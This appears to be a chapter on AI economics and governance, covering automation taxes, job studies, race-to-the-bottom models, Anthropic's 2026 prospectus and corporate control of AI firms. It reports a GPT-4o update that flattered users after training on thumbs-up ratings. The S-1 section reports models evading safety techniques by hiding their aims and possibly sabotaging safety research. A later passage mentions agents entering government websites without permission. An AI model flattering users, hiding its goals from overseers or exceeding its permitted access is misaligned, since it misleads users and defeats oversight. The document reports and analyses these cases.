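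Acemoglu and his co-authors would rather lower taxes on labour and raise them on capital, and they estimate that the best rates would increase employment by about 4%. If Congress will not do that, they suggest an extra tax of about 10% on automating tasks that people still do comparatively well. This would raise the cost of the software in the original example from 115.5 to about 127, and the firm would keep the worker. A machine that costs half as much as the worker would still be much cheaper after the tax. The tasks to tax are hard to identify. Self-checkout is the usual example of automation that replaces cashiers for little gain, but the Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* replies that the cashiers can then do other useful things.

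Michel rejects the premise in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*. He points out that firms have always deducted wages immediately, so letting them do the same for software treats the two equally. He also argues that payroll taxes mostly come out of workers' pay. If he is right, the firm in the example still pays 100 for the worker, who takes home less, and it has no tax reason to automate. The example works only if workers refuse lower pay, and some do. The studies that Acemoglu and colleagues use find that people work roughly 0.5% to 0.75% less when their take-home pay falls by 1%. The tax tilt toward automation is therefore probably real, but smaller than in the example.

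The tax tilt may soon matter less for AI. Taxes change a decision only when AI and a worker cost about the same. If a model can do for 5 what a worker does for 100, no plausible tax will save the job, and as AI gets cheaper, this becomes true of more tasks every year.

### When users' approval trains the model

Customers also influence AI through training. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's answers and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score is called the reward signal.

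On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Within days users posted examples of extravagant flattery, including praise for absurd business plans and for a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It explained that it had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and that this had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

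An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a plain answer earns 8 points for quality and pleases 40% of users, while a flattering one earns 6 and pleases 80%. Training that rewards only quality favours the plain answer. But if training also adds a point for every 10% of users pleased, it favours the flattering answer, which scores 14 to the plain one's 12.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the GPT-4o update felt slightly off, but its standard tests looked good and users in a trial seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. After public complaints, the company corrected the mistake in three days, faster than any regulator could have. The complaints worked because the model's flattery was blatant, and a subtler version might have pleased users for months. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, enough people protested that the company restored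 the old model for paying subscribers almost at once and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026.

### What has happened to jobs so far

The best evidence that AI assists workers comes from a 2025 paper in which Brynjolfsson and two colleagues studied 5,172 customer-support agents. One company gave its agents an AI assistant in stages, so the economists could compare those who had it with those still waiting. The assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average, and new and less skilled agents gained the most.

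Even so, AI that assists workers can eliminate jobs. If each agent resolves 15% more problems per hour, 87 agents can do the work of 100. All 100 keep their jobs only if customers bring 15% more problems. For this reason, the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation* includes how demand responds to lower prices among the factors that determine whether an innovation helps or hurts workers.

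In August 2025, Brynjolfsson's group found signs that AI was replacing young workers, using records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady. The losses were concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks, and they persisted after the group accounted for problems affecting whole firms. However, the study compared occupations and was not an experiment, so other causes, such as technology companies' overhiring during the pandemic, may explain some of the decline.

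Other studies found much smaller effects. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official pay records. By 2024 chatbots were saving users about 3% of their time, and the economists could rule out average effects larger than one or two percent on earnings or hours. In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, published in February 2026, more than 80% reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

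The results are consistent with each other if companies have mostly stopped hiring beginners rather than dismissing people. But all of these data predate the much more capable agents of late 2026. Data on how companies use AI may be a better guide to where it is heading. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that businesses using its AI through their own software were handing over tasks to be automated in 77% of the use it sampled, compared with about half in its chat app.

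### Paying for a different direction

Governments can also influence AI as customers. American public insurance programmes paid for 43% of the country's $4.9 trillion in health spending in 2023, and Acemoglu and colleagues want them to use that buying power to encourage pro-worker AI. Medicare and Medicaid could, for example, pay for care by nurse practitioners who use AI tools. Financial incentives have worked before with electronic health records, which about 10% of American hospitals had when a 2009 law introduced payments and penalties, and nearly all had within a decade. However, that law specified what hospitals should buy, and electronic records were already an established product, whereas pro-worker AI is much harder to specify.

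Differential technological development, which gives safety priority over jobs, means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Nick Bostrom suggested it because the order in which technologies arrive may matter even if people eventually build them all. Suppose a tool for attacking computer networks will arrive in month 12 and a defence against it in month 18. Pausing all research for six months would delay both but still leave six months of danger between them. Moving researchers from attack to defence could close the gap. Anthropic's transfer of staff to security and alignment is a small example within one company.

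The two kinds of technology are sometimes hard to separate. A program that finds flaws in software helps whoever runs it, so it offers protection when the people who can fix the flaws get it first. Alignment research can also speed up the race. Training on human feedback, which safety researchers helped to develop, turned language models that were awkward to use into chatbots that hundreds of millions of people wanted.

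In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025), a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, proposes limiting AI systems according to three properties: autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (breadth) and intelligence (competence at mental tasks). A program that predicts the shapes of proteins can be superhuman but narrow, and a driverless car acts alone but only drives. Aguirre argues that a system with all three properties at or above the level of the best humans could replace people wholesale, and that nobody could control one far above that level. He wants governments to keep developers from building systems that combine all three at that level and to encourage powerful tools, which he thinks could deliver most of the benefits in medicine, science and education.

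He mainly proposes legal caps on the compute used to train and run AI, with stricter rules for riskier systems. He would also change developers' financial incentives by making them strictly liable for harm from systems with all three properties, while exempting those who build tools.

But profit favors AI that works with less human oversight. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that tools tend to become agents because agents are worth more. If a model finishes a task in one minute and a person takes nine minutes to check it, dropping the check makes the work ten times as fast. Aguirre wrote that the systems of the time might be general but needed constant oversight. Since then, the leading developers have begun selling general agents that work for hours by themselves, so their best products are now close to the limit he proposed. Keeping to that limit would now mean taking something away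 from paying customers, whereas in early 2025 it mostly meant giving up a plan.

### Whether anyone can choose well

The economist Joshua Gans, in *WTF is pro-worker AI*, doubts that anyone can tell in advance which tools will help workers. Experts are paid well partly because their skills are scarce, so a tool that lets more people do expert work can lower experts' wages. Universal schooling did this to the few who could once read and write, yet nobody calls it anti-worker. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) adds that a technology's effect on jobs depends on millions of decisions that Washington does not make. Gans has found a real weakness in the argument of Acemoglu and colleagues. They describe five types of technology and call only the type that creates new tasks for people clearly pro-worker, but they also want looser licensing rules so that nurses with AI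 can do some of doctors' work, which falls under a different type.

This criticism applies less to Acemoglu's earlier paper. He agrees that companies are better than officials at finding out which inventions work, and he wants governments to correct only distortions they can measure, as a carbon tax does for pollution. By that standard, changing the tax on labour is easier to defend than subsidising a particular AI teaching assistant.

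A harder problem is that one model can serve both purposes. Acemoglu and colleagues concede that pro-worker AI is "not a fundamentally distinct technology", only a different way of using AI. The same frontier model could guide the untrained worker or advise the trained mechanic. Anyone who wants to protect jobs therefore has to act mainly on products, purchasing and workplace rules, because a model's training has little effect on which way it is used. Still, developers who train their models on long tasks without human help are making automation easier, and they could spend more of that effort on models that explain their work to a supervisor.

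People may also want automation. Few drivers miss navigating with a paper map. When Stanford researchers asked 1,500 American workers in 2025 about the tasks in their own jobs, the workers welcomed automation for 46% of the tasks, often because it would free time for better work. They were neutral or opposed for the rest. Of the start-up products the researchers examined, 41% were aimed at tasks where workers resisted automation or where there was little demand for it. Other people's wishes count too, since a patient may prefer a cheap and accurate diagnosis to a well-paid doctor. But the survey suggests that the market is a poor guide to what workers want, perhaps because their employers choose what to buy.

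How long it makes sense to steer AI towards jobs depends on how capable it becomes. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) use a newer version of their model and find that the benefit of steering grows at first as technology makes labour less valuable. Beyond a certain point the benefit shrinks, and governments do better to redistribute income and steer AI towards improving people's lives directly. The case for pro-worker AI rests partly on the belief that this point is distant because models make too many mistakes to work alone, which becomes harder to defend as agents become more reliable.

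## How competition between developers affects safety and speed

An AI developer that declines to sell what customers want may lose them to a rival. Race pressure is the temptation to spend less time on safety because a rival may get ahead. If each company's cuts to safety lead the others to cut too, the result is a race to the bottom, and all of them end up less careful than they would have liked. Researchers have modelled these races mathematically since at least 2013, and the models help show which races are dangerous and what might make them safer.

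### A simple model of a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. The race has four steps:

- Each team gets a capability at random, and every value between 0 and m is equally likely.
- Each team picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.
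- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number m measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If m is 10, a team that skips every precaution adds only 1 to a score that could reach 10. If m is 1, doing so can bring the weakest team level with the strongest.

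If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all n teams face the same choice, so they pick the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. What happens if one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount x?

Its chance of winning rises by x/m. Whoever wins, the AI works with probability s, so winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e). The difference is s·e, and the expected gain from the cut is x·s·e/m. The cost is an extra risk x of ruining its own AI, which only matters if the team wins, so the expected cost is x/n. Teams have no reason to cut further once the gain equals the cost:

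s·e/m = 1/n, which gives s = m/(n·e)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams choose complete safety. At this level, no team can do better by changing only its own safety, a situation game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Teams don't cut safety to zero because winning is worth less when the winner's AI will probably fail.

With m = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2. The risk of disaster, which Armstrong and colleagues calculate as 1 − m/(n·e), is therefore 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Enmity (e) affects the risk as much as the number of teams (n) does. Two teams choose complete safety if they mind a rival's success only half as much as a disaster (e = 0.5), while five teams do so only if e is 0.2 or less.

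There are five main American developers, and their leaders presumably don't think a rival's success is even a fifth as bad as a catastrophe. By this formula, they should all be taking full precautions. One reason they might not be is that real companies, unlike the teams in the model, don't know exactly how much danger each shortcut adds. A company that believes its shortcuts are harmless will take them even if it has nothing against its rivals.

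### Why more information can raise the risk

Now suppose that every team knows every capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by d. To overtake, the second team has to set its safety more than d below the leader's. It would then win an AI that works with a probability of just under s − d. If it stays behind, the leader's success is worth s(1 − e) to it. It will therefore stay behind only if

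s − d ≤ s − s·e, or s ≤ d/e

A developer with a lead of d can therefore maintain a safety level of at most d/e. If e = 1 and d = 0.1, the leader takes only a tenth of full precautions, and the risk of disaster is 90%.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out a case in which each team knows only its own capability. Their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams, m and e | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows them all |
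|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, m = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, m = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, m = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, m = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the outcome is safest when teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own. In the top row, two such teams both choose a safety level of 0.5. If they know each other's capabilities, the leader can be that careful only with a lead of at least 0.5, which random draws produce a quarter of the time. Otherwise the teams know they are close, and the leader has to take more risk than it would have without that information. It is also dangerous for teams to know only their own capabilities, because those that learn they are weak take more risks to compensate.

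This result concerns information about capability, which developers already advertise when they publish test scores for each new AI system. It may not count against other kinds of openness, such as having an embedded evaluator report whether a company really ran its safety tests. The teams in the model have no way to check one another's precautions or to make promises. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that agreements might let teams escape the equilibrium altogether.

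Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager later replaced the assumption that the highest score always wins with one in which a higher score only makes winning more likely. They find that a race is usually more dangerous the more a small lead improves the odds of winning. Publishing information about capabilities can increase the risk if rivals learn that they are close and compete harder, or reduce it if they learn that they are far apart and have less reason to take risks. Whether openness helps therefore depends partly on how close the race is, and outsiders may not know that until someone publishes.

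### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues call their model simple and list possible additions, such as levels of enmity that vary between teams, rough rather than exact knowledge of capabilities, and uncertainty about how safe a project is. The percentages are useful for showing whether a change raises or lowers the risk, not as forecasts.

The race model's biggest simplification, when applied to AI companies, is probably that developers race only once, for a single prize. Real developers release several AI models a year, and a company that comes second still has customers. They can also respond to what a rival did last time. In the race model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but a careless developer in third place could presumably cause one too.

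The model also includes only the order in which teams finish, so it makes no difference whether the winner takes two years or twenty. But speed matters a great deal if safety research takes time. Suppose that researchers need three more years to learn how to control a certain kind of system. If competition leads companies to build it in two years instead of four, even a company willing to take every precaution will not yet know how to control it.

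*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, argues that companies in most industries have good reasons to make safe products, because customers avoid dangerous ones, courts award damages and regulators impose fines. Competition becomes a problem when these pressures are too weak or too slow to offset the reward for releasing a product early. The paper lists five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety: they trust one another, gain a lot if everyone cooperates, lose a lot if nobody does, lose little by cooperating when others don't, and gain little by exploiting those who cooperate.

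### Racing as a problem of trust

Those conditions decide what kind of game the developers are playing. Suppose two companies can each hold back or race, with these payoffs to the first:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 8 | 0 |
| Race | 6 | 3 |

If the rival races, a company gets 3 by racing and 0 by holding back, so racing is better. If the rival holds back, the company gets 8 by holding back too and only 6 by racing. Both companies do best when neither races, and each races only if it doubts the other. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice when the rival is more than 60% likely to do the same. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a hare. If the 6 were a 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. The company would then do better to race whatever the rival did, so trusting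 the rival wouldn't change its choice.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race between states to build superintelligence resembles the stag hunt. A government that thinks the technology could decide the balance of world power should also expect its rivals to fight to prevent that, and should worry about losing control of the system. It should therefore prefer that nobody race, even if it could win. This argument applies only if leaders take those dangers seriously, because a government that sees superintelligence as merely a very good weapon is in a prisoner's dilemma, where racing looks better whatever its rivals do.

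Even in a prisoner's dilemma, companies may hold back if they meet again and again. Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, models AI development as a game with many rounds, in which auditors look for cheats and the other developers punish any they find. Cooperation can last if each developer cares enough about the future:

δ ≥ (cheating − cooperating) ÷ (cheating − punishment)

Here δ is how much next year's payoff counts compared with this year's. Suppose a developer earns 6 a year by cooperating, or 10 in the first year by cheating and then 2 a year once the others retaliate. Cooperating is worthwhile if δ is at least (10 − 6) ÷ (10 − 2), or 0.5, which most businesses would easily meet.

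However, Young only sketches the proof, and relies on a theorem for games in which everybody sees every violation, but elsewhere in the same model an audit catches a cheat only 80% of the time. In the example, if auditors check every developer every year with that success rate, δ has to be at least 0.56. If they can check only a quarter of them each year, δ has to be at least 0.83.

Rapid AI progress makes this condition harder to meet. If a company sees a one-in-three chance that somebody will win within a year, it can't value next year's payoffs at more than about 0.67 of this year's, since there may be no next round in which to punish anyone. That is enough to sustain cooperation if every company is audited yearly, but not if only a quarter are. Recursive self-improvement therefore makes cooperation harder to sustain, because companies fear later punishment less the more they expect the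 next round to decide the race.

Young is more hopeful about sharing research. If developers pool what they learn, each gains more from taking part as others join, so cooperation could grow instead of breaking down. But in the model, the shared research also makes every developer more capable. Sharing only safety research would avoid some of that, when it can be separated from capabilities research.

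### Signs of race pressure since 2025

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, compared with up to six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its process more efficient. Both accounts could be true, since automated tests are faster and competition gives developers a reason to settle for them.

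Several companies have released AI models before publishing a safety report, or without one. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later, saying that the earlier release had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. In July, xAI launched Grok 4, which it called the most intelligent model in the world, and published its safety report about six weeks later. When a report is late, customers use the model before outsiders can read the test results, though the delay doesn't prove that the company skipped the tests.

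Anthropic has cited competition as a reason for changing its safety rules. When the company loosened its safety framework in early 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic alone to stop training while competitors pressed ahead (Fortune, June 2026). Anthropic denied that it was giving in to market pressure and described the change as a practical response to new political and competitive conditions.

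Armstrong and colleagues' model gives Kaplan some support. If one of five equal teams drops out, with m = 1 and e = 1, the other four raise their safety from 0.2 to 0.25 and the risk falls from 80% to 75%. This is an improvement, but a small one for a company that has given up everything. Anthropic would add that it is more careful than the others, so its departure could increase the risk. But every developer can say the same about itself, and none will stop if they all believe it.

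Developers sometimes slow down despite competition. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 and paused its most advanced training, and Anthropic delayed its next model in November. The formula d/e predicts that a company with a comfortable lead can be careful, and Karpf had already pointed out that Anthropic was winning when it called for a slower pace. OpenAI's decisions are harder to explain that way, but its agents had just entered government websites without permission, so continuing might have hurt the company more than waiting.

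### What Anthropic told its investors

Companies that sell shares to the public must tell buyers what could go wrong. Anthropic did so in October 2026, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes in unusual detail the pressure it faces to race its competitors. The filing commits the company to balancing its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Anthropic's founders also hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so ordinary shareholders could not force them to go faster.

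Competition could push a developer to improve its models faster than it can make them safe. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic expects its success to depend largely on having the best frontier models. The company acknowledges that its models' abilities may therefore "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" matching safety measures. Its list of risks runs to more than 90 pages, and lawyers fill such lists with remote possibilities so that investors can't later claim that nobody warned them, but Anthropic didn't have to attribute this gap to its own commercial strategy.

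Anthropic's warnings about automated research are more specific. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company told investors its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. A model with the wrong aims could undermine the work meant to detect it, or plant faults in the next model. The company also said that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, sometimes by hiding what they are trying to do, and that it may become less able to measure their alignment. Mills notes a related warning that agents may soon do more work than human reviewers can check.

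A week later Anthropic amended the filing. Its own estimates now suggested that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its safety framework for AI dramatically speeding up progress (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Crossing that threshold brings extra safety rules into force. The amended warning is stronger evidence than an ordinary risk warning because the company based it on internal forecasts.

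By June 2026, when Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, its agents could run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents. Anthropic wrote that they might eventually build and train new models on their own, which it calls "closing the loop", and accepted that this might raise the risk of people losing control. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from a close reading of the prospectus that closing the loop is the company's core business plan and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, the company that has argued most loudly for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement also believes it must not let a rival get there first.

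Anthropic's spending adds to the pressure. Rijo puts its commitments at about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Spread evenly, that would be about $45 billion a year, or eight months of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. Some contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand, while customers can cut their use quickly. In the same quarter, the company spent $5 billion on compute at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts, which helped turn an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. In the race model, commitments like these raise e, because a rival's success hurts a company more when it must make its payments regardless.

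Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will bring in embedded evaluators on its own but will pace its development only if the whole industry does. In June, the company had already offered to pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. The State of Brand calls this the least demanding kind of safety pledge, because it requires nothing of Anthropic until somebody builds a verification system, which the company itself thinks could take well over a decade. In a stag hunt, though, a conditional promise is useful because the other hunters learn that you will stay if they do. Anthropic then went somewhat further than its prospectus had suggested when it delayed its next model by six weeks without waiting for other developers.

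### The race to the top

Amodei argues that competition can also make companies safer. In what he calls a race to the top, one company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and others copy it to avoid losing staff, customers or good press. They can also adopt safety techniques it publishes, and the public can use its risk reports to judge the other companies. Amodei accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, but claims that the race to the top is a powerful way to counteract it.

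Suppose we change the model of Armstrong and colleagues so that good practices attract enough staff and customers to recover half the speed a team loses by following them. Cutting safety by x then improves a team's score by only x/2, and the equilibrium safety level doubles to 2m/(n·e). With m = 1 and e = 1, five teams each choose 0.4 instead of 0.2, and two teams choose complete safety. If good practices recovered all of the lost speed, no team would gain by cutting them.

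Most of the evidence that developers copy each other's safety practices comes from Amodei. He says that Anthropic's recruits tell the companies they turned down which practice won them over. His account is plausible, since a few hundred researchers can choose almost any employer in the industry. There is also some public evidence. Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. After Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, four of its rivals signed a White House accord that recommended similar steps. But governments were pressing for both measures, so it is hard to say how much of this was imitation.

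The race to the top also rewards only what outsiders can see. A job applicant can read a published policy but can't find out whether a safety team got the three months it asked for. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that applicants may praise a practice mainly because they want a job at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about what recruits care about. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

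Mowshowitz's main objection is that Anthropic is competing on both safety and capabilities. To set an example from the front, it has to build the most capable models, which encourages other developers to chase its capabilities as well as its safety practices. If the best safety practices are good enough to control superintelligence, spreading them may be worth having less time before it arrives. Mowshowitz thinks they are "still woefully inadequate". If he is right, the competition brings every company to the danger sooner, and better practices will not be enough to protect them.

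Amodei partly concedes this, writing that the strategy works better for the leading company but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He adds that it still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz emphasizes this last point because a company that could set the same example from second place would not need to push the frontier forward.

By the summer of 2022, Anthropic had finished training its first Claude model but did not release it, partly for fear of setting off a race, *Time* magazine later reported. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race began anyway. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, can fairly say that by holding back alone, the company lost a lead and delayed the race by a few months at most. But no single company could have delayed it longer, and it is unclear how much sooner today's models arrived because Anthropic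 decided to compete for first place.

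## Who controls an AI company

When Anthropic held back its first Claude model in 2022, it was a small private company with no products on sale. By the end of November 2026, it had public shareholders, suppliers who owned part of it, and hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments. Many more people now stand to lose money if the company holds back a model, but very few of them could stop it from doing so.

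### Duties, control, money and information

Four different things can give someone a say or a stake in a company:

- A duty obliges directors to consider certain interests when they decide.
- A control right is a legal power to decide, such as electing directors, vetoing a sale or halting a release.
- A money right is a claim on profits or on the proceeds of a sale.
- An information right entitles someone to see documents or to hear about a decision in advance.

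A party can have ownership, voting power, a right to information or a claim to the directors' consideration without having the others. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic's stock, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), but its shares carry no vote on general matters. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees, owns a single share with no claim on profits, yet it elects four of the seven directors. Under the charter in force before the flotation, Anthropic also had to tell the trust in advance if it planned to transfer a sufficiently capable model, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Anthropic's directors must consider everyone whom the company's conduct materially affects, which could be most of humanity, but hardly any of those people can enforce that duty.

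### What Delaware law asks of a public benefit corporation

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts expect the directors of an ordinary company to serve its shareholders in the long run. These directors can delay a product for safety if they can explain how the delay will eventually benefit shareholders.

Since 2013, Delaware has also allowed companies to be public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. For Anthropic, that benefit is the responsible development of AI.

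The law does not specify how much weight each interest gets. Directors comply if they are informed, have no conflict of interest and avoid decisions that nobody of sound judgement would approve. Suppose delaying a model would cost shareholders $5 billion and reduce a danger that nobody can measure. The directors could lawfully delay the model or release it. The law therefore protects a board that chooses to be careful but does little to require care.

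Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. In a private company, those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, they need 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the $1.5 trillion valuation Anthropic expected before its listing, 2% would be $30 billion. Listing cut the stake needed to sue by a factor of 15,000, to $2 million, or about 22,500 shares at the closing price of $88.91 that Zinner gives for November 20, 2026.

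This makes the purpose easier to enforce, since a campaign group with a rich donor could now buy enough shares to sue. The group would still have to show that the directors' decision was far outside the range of reasonable ones. Customers, employees without shares and the general public cannot sue under this law.

A public benefit corporation must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has served its purpose. The directors choose how to measure this, unless the charter specifies it.

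### Why OpenAI's board lost in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, with a cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit's board kept control of both, and formally nobody could overrule the directors. By 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion without getting a seat on the board.

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Almost all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Investors pressed for Altman's return as well. Four days after his dismissal he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were on their way out, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*

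OpenAI's board had the right to choose the chief executive, but it could not make employees work for that person. Most of the company's value lay in its researchers, who could have continued their work at Microsoft, which had chips, cash and a licence to OpenAI's technology. Many also had money at stake, because employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Once employees threatened to leave, the directors had to choose between taking Altman back and overseeing a company with almost no staff.

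In 1997, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over what happens. Real authority often belongs to whoever knows most about the work. OpenAI's directors weakened their position by explaining very little, so employees who might have sided with them had almost no basis for doing so.

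A board might still be able to stop a dangerous model. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about AI safety. A board that showed its staff evidence of a serious danger might have kept the support of many of them. But any board planning a costly decision has to consider whether staff will accept it and what staff could do if they don't.

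### OpenAI after the restructuring

In 2024 OpenAI planned to free its business from the nonprofit's control. It abandoned that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states. That October it turned the business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the corporation and owns 26% of it. Microsoft received about 27%.

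The two attorneys general agreed not to object, on several conditions. The foundation appoints every director of the company and can remove any of them. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.

This last condition is considerably stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation, because it requires directors to pursue a single goal rather than balance several. A public official can also enforce it. If OpenAI's board delayed a model for safety reasons, an investor could hardly complain that the directors had neglected profit.

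The arrangement still depends on people with reasons to want the company to grow. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks it is stronger than earlier proposals. But she points out that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. So does Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. Normally, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee has to find out about a problem in time and choose to step in.

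Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and donated to it, sued to undo the change, arguing that its leaders had betrayed the charity. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding. The new structure survived, but the verdict did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its original promises.

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to go public that year. Its investors therefore still need 2% of the shares to sue over its public purpose, a stake worth $10 billion at the company's October 2025 valuation of $500 billion. Outsiders also know less about OpenAI than about Anthropic, which had to publish its governance arrangements in a prospectus. Aprill says it is very hard to judge how well such companies are governed, because the law makes them disclose so little.

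### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Before its IPO, Anthropic asked its shareholders to give the founders a special class of stock, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The company now has five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Yes | 49.9% of general votes, shared among all holders |
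| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires |
| F (one share) | A company owned by seven founders | No | 50.1% of general votes |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |

The founders keep their 50.1% of the vote however much stock Anthropic sells. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each founder also has about 240 million Class A shares, and that Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit. At that rate, the seven founders' combined 1.68 billion shares come to about 10% of the company. The founders can still outvote everyone else on general matters, including the election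 of the three directors whom the trust does not choose.

Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, points out that any four of the seven founders can decide how the Class F share votes. If no majority agrees, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of Class A shareholders, so a deadlock would leave the decision to public shareholders. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

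Anthropic has also planned for its board to divide on that day into three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* Companies used to adopt this arrangement to slow hostile takeovers, because a buyer could not replace all the directors at one meeting.

Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that Anthropic's trust was to elect a gradually increasing number of the company's directors. Since February 2026 the trust has had the right to elect four, a majority of the board, though one of those seats needs a further approval. Its trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors.

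At the time of the filing, the trust had four trustees and one vacant position. Neil Shah runs a global health organisation, Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for general good governance rather than AI safety. That may matter if the directors have to judge a technical dispute about whether a model is deceiving its testers, since the people who picked them are not specialists either.

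The trust also cannot order a delay. According to Anthropic's prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They can advise and can replace directors who ignore them, but the directors then have to instruct the executives.

### Who can overrule the trust

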